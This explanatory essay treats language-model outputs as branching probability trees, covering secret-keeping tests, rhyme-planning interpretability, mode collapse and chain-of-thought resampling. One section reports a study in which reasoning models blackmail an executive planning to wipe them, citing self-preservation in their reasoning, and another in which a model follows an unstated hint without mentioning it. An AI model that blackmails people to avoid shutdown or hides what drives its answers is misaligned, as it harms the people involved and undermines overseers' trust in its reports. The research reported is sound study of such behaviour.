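The 0.7 and 0.3 split between the kinds of mentor is interpretational multiplicity. The 0.5 is dynamic, because even a mentor who is certainly evil leaves the door unlocked half the time. Sampling one sentence settles an event and also changes the probabilities of what was already true in the story, which affects what happens later. If each kind of mentor is as likely to steal the hero's letters as to lock the door, the probability of the theft rises from 0.22 to 0.37 once the door is locked.

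This is an idealised description of a good predictor, not a finding about a model's internals. A model could produce the 0.22 without representing either version of the mentor if it had learned how often mentors in such stories lock doors.

### Testing for a hidden choice

In this view, an unstated fact stays open until the text settles it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Murray Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, proposes testing this with a game of 20 questions. After a few questions about the object the chat model is supposed to have chosen, the user gives up, asks what it was, and then regenerates the reply. A person who had chosen an object would name it again, but Shanahan and his coauthors expect the model to sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

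*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Wheeler. In Wheeler's story, the other players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each gives an answer consistent with the previous ones.

Regenerating the reply can show that a model had not settled on an object, if the object changes. Getting the same object each time would not show that the model had already settled on it, because a model may strongly favor one answer without having chosen it in advance, as InstructGPT does with 63.

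Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether it was one particular number, rather than asking what it was, and ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, its ten rates of saying yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, which means they almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o came close, with a total of 1.09, mainly because it said yes to seven about 60% of the time. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

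The same researchers had GPT-4o choose a secret object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of runs. But when they reminded it of the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still avoided contradictions in only 27.5% of runs, so many of the contradictions must have some cause other than GPT-4o not having settled on an object.

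In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested models by branching their conversations. A model hosted a game of Hangman, and after four turns the researchers split the conversation. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret word was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed in the first branch and reject the alternatives. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. The table gives the range of pass rates across four models, with 50 conversations for each model and task.

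| What the model could see | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Its earlier hidden reasoning as well | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model limited to the public conversation cannot keep such a secret. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", so the word could be "jazz" or "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The host should say yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model has the same next-token distribution, and that distribution cannot be right for both words. The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. A host that used "jazz" in every game could stay consistent without any memory.

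So the evidence mostly supports the claim that unstated facts stay open until written, if "written" includes text the user cannot see. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* already notes in a footnote that a model could record its object in a hidden monologue.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A model can nonetheless lean strongly toward a word long before writing it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can associate with a concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found active features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

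When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to read a future word off a model's internals doesn't prove that the model planned it. For example, a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable but has no plan. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

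They found this over short distances in Qwen-3, a family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version activated features for "accountant", which led it to write "an" instead of "a". Suppressing those features made "an" less likely. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

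Other work also finds differences between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that signs of rhyme planning at the line break grow with model size in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In *What's the plan?* (2026), intervening at the line break could change the coming rhyme in Gemma2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

These findings are consistent with describing the model's possible outputs as a tree of branches with probabilities. If most branches from the line break end in "rabbit", that ending is already likely at the line break, and the features help explain how the model arrives at it. The experiments show that, in at least some models, where the sentence is going can affect which words come before the ending.

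The rhyme results are also compatible with the failures at Hangman. The model computes its candidates from the text so far, so runs with the same text start with the same candidates. The model can therefore consistently favor "rabbit", but it cannot preserve a random choice that isn't written in the text.

### How chat training narrows the tree

In 2022 janus compared davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models. Janus asked both whether bugs are real. Davinci's replies varied, while text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often giving each token a probability above 99%. Janus called this mode collapse.

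When janus rewrote part of the reply, the model adapted to the change and then often returned to almost the same ending, so the narrowing went beyond a strong preference for certain words. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before any new answers appeared.

Janus's observations of the collapse stand, but Janus was wrong to attribute it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and later published a correction. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used the same feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" training method. It later emerged that OpenAI had trained the model to imitate highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in this model than in models trained with RLHF, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied output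 than base models.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing systematically with the branching factor. For a single next-token distribution it is

exp(−Σ_i *p_i* ln *p_i*).

The expression in brackets is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Its exponential is the effective number of possible next tokens. Five equally likely tokens give 5. Five tokens with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 give about 4.0, because the least likely tokens add little. Two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 give about 1.06. For a longer text, Yang and colleagues average the entropy over all the tokens before taking the exponential.

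They compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks including exam questions, news articles and stories. For each prompt they drew 50 samples at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the chat models. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where it could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion effective openings and the chat model about six.

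The branching factor also tended to fall as a text grew longer, in both base and chat models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, the researchers replaced the start of the model's own text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. A model's own output therefore tends to narrow what comes next, and chat training adds to this existing effect.

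The researchers suspected that chat training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contains. To test this, they had a small chat model supply single words whenever a large base model was uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. So a few words can be enough to narrow the range of likely continuations, though the test does not show that training works only in this way.

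The study also helps to explain the confusion over RLHF, because it found that the training method that reduces branching most varies between models. When one series of models wrote stories, training to imitate example answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and further training on people's preferences lowered it only to 2.17. In OLMo 2, another open family, imitation had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter model and preference training in the 13-billion-parameter one.

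These figures count different wordings, so a high branching factor may include many ways of saying the same thing. The gap between base and chat models also depends on the task and settings. On science exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the largest Llama 3 base model had a branching factor of 1.31 and its chat version 1.28. Chat models still branch, but a user who asks one for five story openings may get small variations on a single opening.

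### Resampling a model's reasoning

Researchers now use branching to study reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They cut the reasoning off at some point, generate many continuations from there and compare the outcomes. Doing this just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence changes the likely answer.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe it that afternoon. Some models respond by blackmailing him. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

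A sentence can seem unimportant because the model expresses the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted how many attempts this took. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that the assistant's survival takes precedence over ethics, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences about planning the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

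This is evidence against the natural reading that these models blackmailed the executive because they wanted to survive. But it covers only one scenario, and Macar and colleagues caution that what a model writes may not match what happens inside it.

They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns barely changed the rate of blackmail. When the model itself generated sentences with similar meanings from the same point, the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding reasoning badly, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. Experiments that edit a chain of thought by hand can therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects the model's behavior.

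Resampling can also trace influences that the reasoning never mentions. In another experiment, a prompt said that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. The researchers moved the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt with no hint and generated 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. Across 40 questions, the rise was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint worked by slightly biasing many steps rather than through a single false step.

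Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They generated 50 continuations from every step of Qwen3 models' answers to maths problems, and measured how often the continuations reached the model's original answer. In one geometry problem, a step that checked whether point A was misplaced raised the probability of the model's eventual correct answer from about 52% to 94%. An earlier, very similar-looking check of the problem's setup had no effect.

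Steps with a clear effect were rare. Language models asked to pick them out from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the data allowed. Training a model for this task helped considerably with wrong answers but much less with correct ones.

Many correct answers were also likely from the start. With thinking mode on, the smallest Qwen3 model's probability of a correct answer stayed above one half at every step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off. The 61% may be somewhat high, because Du and colleagues left out the longest chains of thought, which probably came from harder problems. Even so, a tree can contain many chains of thought that nearly all reach the same answer.

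Yang and colleagues restarted a reasoning model's answers from the 25th and the 200th token and found that accuracy dropped, especially from the 200th. They recommend branching early. But if the settings stay the same and the starting texts are typical, a restarted answer is an ordinary sample, so average accuracy should not change. The drop may come from how they selected the starting texts or from a change in settings.

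### One answer is one draw

When a model answers a question, the user sees one branch. If a model recommends surgery in 70% of runs, someone who asks once has a 30% chance of getting different advice, and the reply may give no sign of this. Asking the same question several times in fresh conversations is a simple way to check how much the answers vary, and is most useful when the decision matters or when someone wants to make a general claim about how the model behaves.

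Rare behaviour takes many more draws to find. If a model does something in 1% of draws, 100 draws have a 63% chance of including it, and 300 draws have a 95% chance. If a behaviour never appears in 100 draws, its true rate could still be about 3%. Sample size also limits the resampling studies. With 50 continuations, an estimate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so Du and colleagues combined data from neighbouring steps to detect smaller changes.

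More draws make the estimate more precise, but only for that prompt and those settings. A slightly different question can produce a different distribution, as InstructGPT's most frequent "random" numbers showed. Even a perfect estimate doesn't explain how the model produces the distribution. A million continuations of the mentor story could establish that the mentor locks the door 22% of the time without revealing whether the model represents two kinds of mentor. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the model, as they did with the rhymes.
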